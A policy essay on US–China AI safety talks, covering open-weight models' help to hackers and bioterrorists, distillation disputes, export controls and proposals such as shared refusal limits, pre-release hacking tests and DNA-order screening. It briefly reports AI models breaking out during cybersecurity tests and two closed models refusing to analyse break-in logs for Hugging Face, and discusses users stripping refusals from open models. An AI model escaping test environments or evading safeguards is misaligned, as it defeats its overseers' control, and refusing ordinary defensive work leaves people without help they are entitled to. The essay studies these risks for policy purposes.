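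No one seems to have measured the gap between open and closed models for biological weapons, and the British institute warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. Estimates of the overall gap are a rough guide. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and at an average of four months for the period since January 2026, while CAISI's figure for DeepSeek was eight months. If biological knowledge follows the same pattern, the planning help that Anthropic measured in May 2025 became available from open models sometime between August 2025 and January 2026. No attack is known to have happened since then, which fits the view that materials and laboratory skill are still the main obstacles, though a serious attempt could easily take more than a year to prepare.

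The two dangers therefore call for different priorities. AI already does some of the hacking work that requires the rarest skills, and defenders are rushing to install security fixes. Protection against biological attacks depends more on keeping materials and equipment away from dangerous people. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check their customers, a measure Michael O'Hanlon supports in the Brookings collection.

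### What defenders gain from open models

Defenders benefit from the same lack of restrictions. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and search its systems for flaws without sending patient records to another company. It can adapt the model to its own software, and no developer can withdraw the model during an emergency. In July, Hugging Face used the open model GLM 5.2 to analyze the logs of the break-in after two closed models refused.

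Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right about different defenders. A software company that uses an open model to find a flaw in its product can write one fix for all its customers, but each customer still has to install it, and attackers can target those who haven't.

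Public tests of open models could help with that problem. Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests that organizations use its results to decide which flaws to fix first. If a test shows that GLM-5.3 can exploit a flaw in a program, an organization that has connected that program to the internet should fix the flaw sooner. The institute has not yet tested whether setting priorities this way improves security.

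Large organizations are best able to use such advice. In May, Bessent said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix their vulnerabilities, and would turn to regional and community banks afterward. That order makes sense for protecting the financial system, but the smallest banks, which have the fewest security staff, wait the longest while the models available to attackers improve.

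## The disagreement over restricting open models

The US and Chinese governments would both like to keep ransomware gangs and terrorists from using AI, but they disagree about open-weight models because the strongest ones are Chinese. For example, they could agree to ban the release of weights for any model that writes a working exploit in more than 10% of attempts on a standard test. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 succeeded in about 12% of attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in about 14%. Under such a rule, Z.ai would have had to keep GLM-5.3 closed, but Anthropic would not have had to change anything because it never planned to release Mythos Preview's weights. Nearly all of the burden would therefore fall on Chinese companies, even though the rule would apply equally to both countries.

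### What open release is worth to each side

DW reports that Chinese developers turned to open models partly because American export controls left them short of advanced chips. A company without enough chips to serve millions of foreign customers can let those customers run the model on their own machines. Foreign businesses also worry less about their data when they don't have to send it to China.

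The strategy has worked well. In July 2026 an official at China's industry ministry put total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The number of users is smaller, since automated systems often download the same model many times. A better measure is how many new models developers have built on an existing one. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) counts more than 113,000 built on Alibaba's Qwen and 27,000 built on Llama, from the American company Meta.

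American companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, also release model weights. But Nvidia earns most of its money from chips and OpenAI from closed models, so both could give up open releases more easily than Moonshot or Z.ai. Among Americans, the customers who use open models would probably lose the most from restrictions. Nearly 200 US startups have urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (2026).

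### How American officials have described the problem

The Journal's May 6 report mentioned attacks using open-source tools. A week later, Bessent described a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting "the most powerful" models, which at the time were closed and American. A government could pursue that aim by making Anthropic and OpenAI guard their models better, without restricting open models. According to Lawder, Bessent also said that the US would put its own best practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world". China probably did not see that as an offer to write the rules together.

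The emphasis changed in July, after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3. Froman's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* presents the model as a shock to the market. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman that it was probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. They had also looked at putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply.

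In public, however, they mostly accused Chinese companies of theft. On July 21 Bessent said that the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft", according to MeriTalk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the same distinction.

By November, Bessent was talking about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. In AsiaOne's account of the interview, he didn't name a model or an attack, and his remedy was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A lead helps defenders if they can use the better models to find and fix flaws first, but neither a lead nor sanctions can take GLM-5.3 away from a gang that has downloaded it. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, and the company still released GLM-5.3 the next year. Tougher sanctions might lead Chinese companies to release fewer powerful models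 later, by making it harder for them to earn money abroad.

### Distillation

The theft Bessent and Kratsios had in mind is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. In the original method, from 2015, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to possible answers. If the teacher labels a blurry photograph 70% cat, 25% fox and 5% car, the student learns that this cat looks a bit like a fox, which the label "cat" alone would not show. Customers of a commercial model usually see only its finished text, so someone who wants to distill Claude sends it a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers.

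Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American developers object when a competitor does it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

On April 23 the White House made a similar accusation in a memorandum, NSTM-4. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, principally in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. They used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to the passage quoted by Asia Times. The memorandum imposed no penalties, but it committed the government to share information with American companies, help them coordinate and develop defenses, and "explore" ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

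A House committee had gone further the day before, approving a bill that would give the government 180 days to identify who was extracting capabilities from American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The government would publish a list of them and could then impose sanctions. The State Department also told its diplomats to warn other countries about the three Chinese companies.

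It is hard to tell how much Chinese models owe to distillation. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), they would amount to:

16,000,000 × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens

Developers first train a frontier model on trillions of tokens, so this would be far too little to build one from scratch. It could still be very useful later in training, when a model learns to reason through problems and use tools. Kratsios conceded in the memorandum that the copies do not match the originals' full performance. Just Security, which favors sanctions, acknowledges that the public evidence comes from companies that say they are victims and does not show how much any one Chinese laboratory relies on distillation. After Kimi K3 appeared, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's,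 according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Distillation can also help non-state attackers. A student model can learn to program from an American model's harmless answers, and that skill can later be used for hacking. If the student model's developer releases the weights, the public gets part of an ability that the American company had kept behind safeguards. Stopping distillation could therefore delay the open release of such abilities. But Chinese companies can also improve their models by other means, and the administration would have the same complaint even if they kept every copied model closed. An agreement on distillation would settle a commercial dispute but only slow the spread of dangerous models.

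### Beijing's case for openness

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on July 27. It argued that the Chinese models were released at nearly the same time as the leading American ones, and that some were already ahead. The argument about timing is weak, since a company can collect and use another model's answers within weeks.

The ministry responded again after three American security agencies issued an advisory about distillation on September 8. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and that helps bring the benefits of AI to developing countries. It also said Chinese open models are available to companies everywhere, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but offered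 to discuss AI risks in the new dialogue. The statement does not mention criminals or terrorists.

Chinese critics also accuse the United States of a double standard. Fudan University's example is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor launched in March without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Developers discovered this from an internal label. The example shows how much American companies rely on Chinese models, but it is a poor comparison. Moonshot had published the weights for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude's answers.

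President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. That month, China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg. One founding member, Pakistan, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If Beijing agreed with Washington to restrict open models, it would disappoint the countries it is courting.

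Chinese experts recognize the danger. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warns that extremists could use AI to learn about biological and chemical weapons, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Cai Cuihong of Fudan says the two countries should cooperate on problems including cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud. But according to aisafetychina, she cautions that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security threats. She thinks cooperation should focus on specific high-risk uses.

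This position is reasonable for phishing or fraud, where the police can pursue the offender and the model is one tool among many. It is less convincing for a model that can write exploits for widely used software, because the same ability serves every harmful use and nobody can withdraw the model later.

### Beijing's own export controls

China may restrict access to some of its own AI. In early July, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On October 16, the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies.

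National security and competition with the United States are the main motives, but the commerce ministry also wants to prevent misuse. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own and threaten critical infrastructure.

The details appear in AsiaOne's article and in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026).

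| What a Chinese company provides abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Not covered |
| New open-source releases of controlled technology | Simplified licensing |
| Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities | Could be restricted |
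| Core technology of models trained on sensitive national data | Prohibited |
| Agents designed for national defense or critical infrastructure | Prohibited |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a successor of the same size would be above the threshold. Copies people have already downloaded would not be affected. Parameter count is a crude measure of danger because a smaller model can be better at hacking if its developer trained it for that.

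How much the draft would restrain open releases depends on how licenses are granted. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with Chinese state television described licenses for open releases as automatic. The account also reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. If approval is automatic, the rule would give Beijing a record of what companies release without blocking any releases. Officials could later make the procedure stricter, for example by requiring a hacking test before they grant a license. Public comment closed on November 15, and the ministries do not seem to have published a final version since.

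The draft weakens the claim that China opposes limits on openness on principle. Beijing seems to object mainly to Washington deciding which Chinese models are too dangerous. The US government has also tried to control who may use American models. In June, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but later lifted the restriction.

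### Safety arbitrage

Kyle Chan makes the best-known argument for joint rules in the exchange that Brookings published with Tsinghua University's security center. Chan worries about "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive AI system in either country. Suppose five models are equally good at planning a cyberattack. Four refuse 99% of dangerous requests and the fifth refuses 40%. On average they refuse about 87%, but the average doesn't matter to an attacker who can choose:

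attacker's chance of an answer = 1 − lowest refusal rate = 1 − 0.40 = 60%

If the four careful developers raised their refusal rate to 99.9%, the attacker's chance of success would still be 60%. Only the fifth model's developer can reduce that chance, and that developer may be in the other country. Chan therefore wants common guidelines, and a country with strict rules has an interest in its rival's rules.

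Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese participants, replies that action by two countries is not enough, because attackers would turn to the least regulated system anywhere, which Zheng calls "security arbitrage". Zheng compares AI with nuclear weapons, where governments kept terrorists out by controlling scarce materials, making each state responsible for the companies on its territory, and agreeing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Only the last applies easily to AI, because anyone can copy a model. Zheng therefore proposes that the United States and China agree on red lines and then take them to the UN. The aim is to prevent the most catastrophic uses without denying countries the technology in general.

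For now, Chan's narrower approach would cover most of the problem, since American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the strongest models. A third country's model would undermine an agreement only if it were about as capable as theirs. Zheng's objection will become more important as developers elsewhere catch up, so the two governments would have to bring in other countries before then. Under either proposal, attackers could still use open models that are already public, so a new agreement could only slow further improvement in what attackers have.

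Qi Haotian agrees with much of Chan's argument but, unlike Chan, thinks the worst risks arise when a capable model is combined with poor policing, a badly supervised laboratory or an unprotected network. Qi would therefore start with small, practical steps on specific misuses and avoid "broad limitations on capability diffusion", partly because these could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. This is in effect an argument against restricting open models, though Qi supports safeguards on models' answers to chemical and biological questions.

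Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough. Laboratories and computers, unlike nuclear plants, are not housed in large, distinctive buildings that inspectors can look for. O'Hanlon also thinks such measures can work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other, and he urges China and Taiwan to find a settlement both can accept. Making that a condition for cooperation would delay all of it, though he may be right in the long run.

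### Common limits on harmful answers

Chan's first proposal is a shared set of restrictions on the help models may give with hacking, chemistry and biology. The United States would gain stronger safeguards on Chinese models that anyone can use. China would gain protection from attackers who use American models, and a reply to officials who call its own models dangerous. Neither country would have to reveal much, since a rule against helping someone grow anthrax need not include instructions for growing it. The two countries would have to agree on what counts as harmful, and American negotiators would resist any definition that included political speech.

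The proposal works well for closed models, but an open model's refusals at release matter little if users can remove them afterward. In the example above, the lowest refusal rate would then be close to zero, whatever the guidelines required.

Developers could make the restriction more durable by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This is practical for some biology, because few ordinary users need to know how to make a virus more contagious, but much less so for hacking, because a model needs almost the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it. A joint rule for open models could therefore start with biology, where Chinese companies would lose few customers. For hacking, the two governments would have to discuss whether and when a company may release a model's weights.

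### Testing before release

A test before release gives a government its last chance to act on an open model. In a small precedent, British and American government testers published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability after Moonshot introduced the model on July 16 and before it posted the weights on July 27. Z.ai later waited two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making every model's access to the American market depend on tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, regardless of where the model was developed. China could keep its models on sale in the United States, and Washington would learn what those models could do before attackers got them. But Chinese companies would have to show unreleased models to a rival government, and Beijing would presumably ask for the same access to American models.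 Washington would find that very hard to grant, especially for a model like Mythos Preview.

Each country could instead test its own companies' models by an agreed method and tell the other only whether a model had passed. Testers would first have to remove the model's refusals, because attackers will do the same. But any pass mark strict enough to stop GLM-5.3 would still have the unequal effect described at the start.

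A delay would be easier for China to accept than a ban. For example, a company whose model fails the hacking test could be required to wait eight weeks before releasing the weights, while security firms and software makers use the model to look for flaws. That would give defenders four times as long as Z.ai did. The company could still sell access through its own website, which Beijing's draft rules do not restrict, so it would lose only part of its income. It would also lose some of the publicity of an immediate release, and competitors could catch up in the meantime. Eight weeks is too short to fix every flaw, but it would help defenders, and Chinese companies might accept the losses.

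### Information about attackers

Chan also suggests that the two governments tell each other about people who try to misuse models, including how they behaved, what they typed and who they might be. If a gang used an American model to write phishing messages and a Chinese one to write exploits, each developer would see only half of the plan, but investigators could recognize the whole attack by comparing records. Chan points to earlier cooperation on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, which he acknowledges was limited.

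The exchange could reveal how a company detects abuse. Anthropic looks for networks of fake accounts both to catch criminals and to stop distillation, so a detailed report on a criminal network might help a Chinese laboratory distill its models undetected. The two governments also disagree about who counts as a non-state attacker. Anthropic attributed one large spying campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, and Washington could not usefully report such a group to Beijing. American officials would also worry that China might use the names of suspected hackers to pursue its critics abroad.

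Even American companies share little of this information with one another. Their lawyers are unsure what antitrust law allows, according to Just Security's article on distillation, which recommends that the government issue clear guidance. The developer of an open model usually has no records to share, so the most useful information would come from victims and from companies that rent out computers. The two governments could begin by sharing technical details of attacks by ordinary criminal gangs, such as the gangs' server addresses, and leave out names.

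### Screening DNA orders

O'Hanlon favors checking people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and verify that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. These checks apply whichever model helped the customer plan the order, so they avoid the dispute over open weights.

Here too, if American companies check their customers and some Chinese companies don't, or the reverse, an attacker will order from those that don't. Both countries have large suppliers, so each benefits directly when the other's suppliers are careful. The burden is modest, consisting of some expense for the companies, a few delays for researchers, and the work of agreeing on a list. Publishing the complete list would help attackers, but software can check an order against an encrypted version without revealing the list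 to the company.

An attacker could evade screening by splitting a DNA order among several companies or buying a machine to make the DNA. AI design tools may also be able to alter a toxin's sequence until it no longer resembles anything on the list, so the software has to estimate what a sequence does as well as check what it looks like. Still, of the four measures, screening would require the least from either country's AI companies and be the easiest to agree on. It would do nothing about hacking, where the evidence that open models help attackers is strongest.

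## Why these three subjects and not a wider safety agenda

No public document explains why the United States and China would discuss unexpected model behavior, autonomous weapons and non-state attackers using open models instead of other dangers. Biology was not on the list the Wall Street Journal reported in May, although the two governments would probably find it easier to agree on screening DNA orders than on restricting open models.

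The agenda also stayed open for months. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the two sides had yet to settle it. In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, had suggested that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves", and planned to complain about distillation. The article did not mention autonomous weapons, and Chen's sources warned that the agenda could still change.

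Beijing has explained even less. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves Washington to shape many of the proposed subjects. Bessent has given a reason for discussing non-state attackers, but the explanations below for the list as a whole are inferences from what officials said and did.

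### What the list leaves out

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (harms to society from the wide use of AI). Xiao recommends these categories for the dialogue but narrows the first to misuse by non-state actors. That leaves out misuse by governments, which neither Washington nor Beijing is eager to discuss. The table applies the categories to the Journal's list and to some subjects missing from it, partly following Xiao's classifications.

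| Subject | Category | On the Journal's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected model behavior, including loss of control | Malfunction | Yes |
| Cyberattacks by non-state actors | Malicious use | Yes, if they use open tools |
| Biological weapons | Malicious use | Not by name |
| Disinformation and deepfakes | Malicious use | Not by name |
| Jobs, education and the protection of children | Systemic | No |
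| Autonomous weapons | None | Yes |
| Limits on computing power or on the race to build more capable systems | None: a remedy | No |
| Chip export controls | None: a trade policy | No |

Autonomous weapons don't fit any category, since a weapon can be dangerous while doing exactly what its owner wants. The list also leaves out systemic risks, although Xiao thinks they may be the least politically sensitive subject and so the easiest place for the two governments to show goodwill. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, takes the opposite view, arguing that the two countries' ideas about social disruption differ as much as their political systems. Both could be right, because officials can easily share what they know about retraining workers without agreeing on a policy. They also have less need to agree, since each government can retrain its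 own workers whatever the other does.

Disinformation is harder to discuss because each government suspects the other of spreading it. CNAS points out that mutual distrust over COVID-19 similarly complicates any discussion of biological misuse. But the phrase "attacks by non-state actors" is broad enough to include a biological attack, so negotiators could have meant to cover the subject without naming it.

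### Dangers that hurt both countries

One explanation is that the chosen dangers threaten both governments, whoever wins the AI race. A gang that shut down an international payment system would harm both American and Chinese banks. In May, Xiao, of Tsinghua CISS, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap", aisafetychina reported. The center argues that no country can manage some of the most serious risks alone.

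But biology should also have been on the list if shared danger were the only test. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, discusses biological risks alongside cyberattacks as shared concerns. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also includes both in its short list but omits autonomous weapons.

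The next table compares the Journal's list with other proposed agendas.

| Agenda (2026) | Model malfunctions | Military AI | Misuse | Biology by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, January | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CNAS, May 4 | In weapons only | Yes | No | No |
| The Journal's list, May 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sun Chenghao, May, in aisafetychina | Yes | Nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, July | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
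| American plans in Chen, September | Unclear | No | Cyberattacks | No |
| Xiao, September | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Malfunctions and misuse appear on most of the lists, as the first explanation predicts. There is less agreement on military AI. Three of the agendas leave it out, while CNAS calls it the "most tractable issue" because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation and because Washington already has principles on military AI that it can defend.

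Jake Sullivan's January article names all three of the Journal's subjects, along with the danger that AI-powered trading could crash the markets. Unofficial talks had already covered the subjects before then. Magnier's *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* describes participants in early 2024 trying to define an autonomous weapon. The Journal's list may have come from these existing expert discussions. According to Chen, Craig Mundie, who co-chairs one of the unofficial dialogues, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals before the September talks. But nobody has said publicly that the list came from Mundie's group.

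### What went wrong in Geneva

The governments may also have wanted to avoid repeating their first official talks on AI, held in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The American aims for those talks were narrow. A US official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* said the two sides would exchange views on technical risks, focusing mainly on advanced systems, and did not plan to reach any agreements. The official also said the Americans would raise concerns about the Chinese military's use of AI.

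The two governments met to discuss shared risks, but each used the meeting to complain about the other's conduct. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) stressed safe and trustworthy systems and complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs, supported a leading role for the United Nations and objected to American "restrictions and pressure". AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) led with these accusations.

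Rush Doshi, a former Biden administration official, blames Beijing for sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, similarly describes American technical experts facing Chinese diplomats who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

China's delegation included its science ministry, its industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, but the foreign ministry's department for North America led it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilize relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks. The Americans treated them as a specialized discussion of risk. Sending more Chinese engineers would not have resolved this difference in aims as long as they took instructions from officials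 who did not share the American goal.

If the governments had learned from Geneva, the 2026 dialogue would probably have narrower subjects and more technical delegations. The Journal's list is narrower, since it leaves out global governance and chips. But the choice of leaders suggests that the delegations are not more technical. According to Chen, Beijing considered Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. It chose He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks. Washington also planned to raise distillation, which risked repeating Geneva's exchange of complaints. Geneva therefore explains why experts recommended a short list better than it explains what officials did.

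Singer also argues that the Chinese side has changed since 2024. Chinese institutions have begun to invest in safety, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks resembled his own company's. Because both sides have now run tests, testing is easier for them to discuss.

### Mythos as the spur

China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS reports that no further discussions followed. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Twenty-nine days later, the Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering talks.

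MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes an American official who said before the Beijing summit that the administration wanted to use the meeting to "open up a conversation" and establish a channel. In an interview during the summit, Bessent called Mythos a "step function jump" in power and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. In the same interview, quoted by Geopolitechs, he linked the planned protocol to keeping such models from non-state actors.

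Beijing had its own reasons to be alarmed. Anthropic included no Chinese institutions in Project Glasswing and refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. Attackers with a similar model could therefore target Chinese banks that had not been able to check their systems with Mythos. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Chinese think tank, cited Mythos in May as an example of how fast AI was advancing, according to aisafetychina. Singer told Chen that Chinese officials had also expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

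This is strong evidence that Mythos affected the timing, but weaker evidence that it affected the choice of subjects, because Sullivan had listed all three before Anthropic announced the model. Mythos also had little to do with autonomous weapons, and it was a closed model, while the Journal wrote of attackers using open-source tools. The connection was probably the expectation that someone would soon release an open model with similar skills. Chen reports that Washington was worried about a future Chinese model at that level.

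The break-ins during cybersecurity tests can't explain the original list either, because OpenAI, Anthropic and the others disclosed them only after the Journal's article appeared. But the break-ins did make unexpected behavior more urgent by September, when the United States proposed the incident channel.

### Limits on development

The remaining explanation is that wider subjects would have slowed AI development or reopened the dispute over chips. Trump came close to expressing the concern about slowing development in May, when he told Fox News that agreeing on guardrails with China was hard "when we are competing with each other", although he also said that he wanted some.

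Bessent has been at least as firm about staying ahead of China. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported his warning in June. By September he was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). An official with that view can still discuss criminals who might attack American banks, but is unlikely to offer to limit American models.

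A simplified calculation shows why some safety measures are much harder to negotiate than others. Suppose both countries agreed to cap the computing power used to train any one model, and that the extra safety was worth 10 points to each. Suppose the cap also shrank the American lead, which cost Washington 15 points and gave Beijing 15:

United States: 10 − 15 = −5

China: 10 + 15 = 25

Suppose that sharing warnings about criminal hackers is also worth 10 points to each country but does not affect the lead. Both measures total 20 points, but Washington would accept only the second. The points are invented, but an equal cap would very likely affect the two countries unequally. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that private AI investment in the United States is about 23 times China's, so a limit that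 stops only the largest projects would mostly stop American ones.

China has not always pressed for firm international limits either. In early September, it signed the Carolina Principles, which the United States promoted among the G20 countries to discourage AI-specific rules. Chen calls this a rare case of the two countries agreeing on technology. Beijing gave up little by signing, since it already regulates AI at home and the principles discourage new rules without forbidding them. But the signature makes it harder to argue that China wanted a strict agenda and only Washington blocked it.

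Resistance to limits explains most of the omissions. It explains the inclusion of autonomous weapons less well, because a serious agreement on them would restrict what both militaries can build. CNAS argues that talks could begin with existing American principles and distinguish accidents from intended attacks without putting unrealistic limits on new weapons. If officials had something similar in mind, they planned a less ambitious discussion than the term "autonomous weapons" suggests.

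### Chip export controls

American export controls already limit computing power, but only for China. They restrict which advanced chips and chipmaking machines companies can sell there. Beijing complained about the controls in Geneva and has kept complaining since.

At the May summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Fudan University notes that Trump first said the subject hadn't come up, then that it had and that "something could happen". During the summit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none as of Fudan's late-May analysis. Beijing disliked American conditions that would send the chips through the United States for testing and give the US government a share of the revenue.

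Fudan's authors call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. They have a point, because counting chips that cross a border is much easier than checking a promise to test models carefully. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep trade and safety separate so that a trade dispute does not stop experts from discussing safety.

American specialists disagree about how the controls affect the talks. Domino Theory describes four positions:

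- Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under President Biden, wants tighter ones. He thinks China will use the American wish for talks to extract concessions, and that a larger lead would let Washington choose sensible rules and then press Beijing to adopt them.
- Anthropic argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products before testing them properly. The company also benefits commercially when its Chinese competitors are short of chips.
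- The technology analyst Paul Triolo replies that a strategy of publicly denying China technology will make technical talks on safety harder.
- Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in return for an agreement on AI safety.

Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal. A practical reason for caution is that once a Chinese company has received 75,000 chips, it can keep using them for years, even if Beijing stops cooperating a month later. Washington could deliver the chips in stages, but officials would then have to agree before each delivery that China had met its safety commitments. That would bring into the dialogue the dispute that both Singer and McGuire want to keep out.

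The dispute was still unresolved in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported new friction over American restrictions just before the presidents met. George Chen, a consultant interviewed in the article, said farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and the two sides might want to begin with something easy. The same preference for early results probably influenced the AI agenda in May.

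The evidence suggests that these three subjects were left after each side avoided those where it had the most to lose. They were worth discussing because they endangered both countries, and Mythos made them urgent. The two sides still disagreed about the agenda, as Washington tried to include distillation and exclude chips, while Beijing wanted roughly the reverse.

### What Treasury leadership implies

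Bessent's leadership may also have shaped the agenda. Fudan's analysis attributes his leadership partly to timing, because David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had moved to a different role in March and the two countries' trade teams were already discussing AI. The risk of an attack on banks also falls naturally to a treasury secretary.

According to the analysis, focusing on non-state actors shifts attention from military rivalry to an enemy both countries can agree on. This fits Bessent's role as a finance official, since he can discuss protecting payment systems but has no authority to negotiate limits on drones. Defense officials would have to join the dialogue, or discuss weapons separately, before it could produce a detailed military agreement.

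The trade channel also affects how much attention AI gets. Xinhua's report on the September meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has AI in its headline but only one sentence about it, after several on trade. In November, Bessent presented the AI dialogue alongside new trade and investment boards, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The trade board is meant to identify tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Officials preparing for a summit may spend more time on those cuts than on what counts as an AI incident.

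The arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He meet regularly and can take a problem straight to their presidents, which a delegation of engineers could not do. Chinese officials also saw the AI talks as a major result they could present at the September summit, according to Chen, which gave them a reason to continue the talks.

A quarrel over trade could interrupt cooperation on safety, and the current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. In Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026), Triolo warned in July that Chinese retaliation for American sanctions could prevent both the AI dialogue and the September summit. Both took place, which is modestly encouraging. But the United States does not appear to have imposed the sanctions on AI companies that Bessent had threatened, so the dialogue has not yet faced the retaliation Triolo described.

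### Whether the talks help Beijing

Some critics would prefer no dialogue at all. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China could be trusted and thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Others say Beijing complied poorly with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement. If they are right, it is reasonable to doubt that China would keep a promise about AI.

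Officials may also delay useful policies to protect the next meeting. The sanctions threatened in July may be an example. Washington could have held back for other reasons, such as the cost to American companies that use Chinese models, but McGuire's warning about concessions is worth taking seriously. Xiao herself suggests that the two sides avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. With three presidential meetings between September and December, following that suggestion could prevent new restrictions for months.

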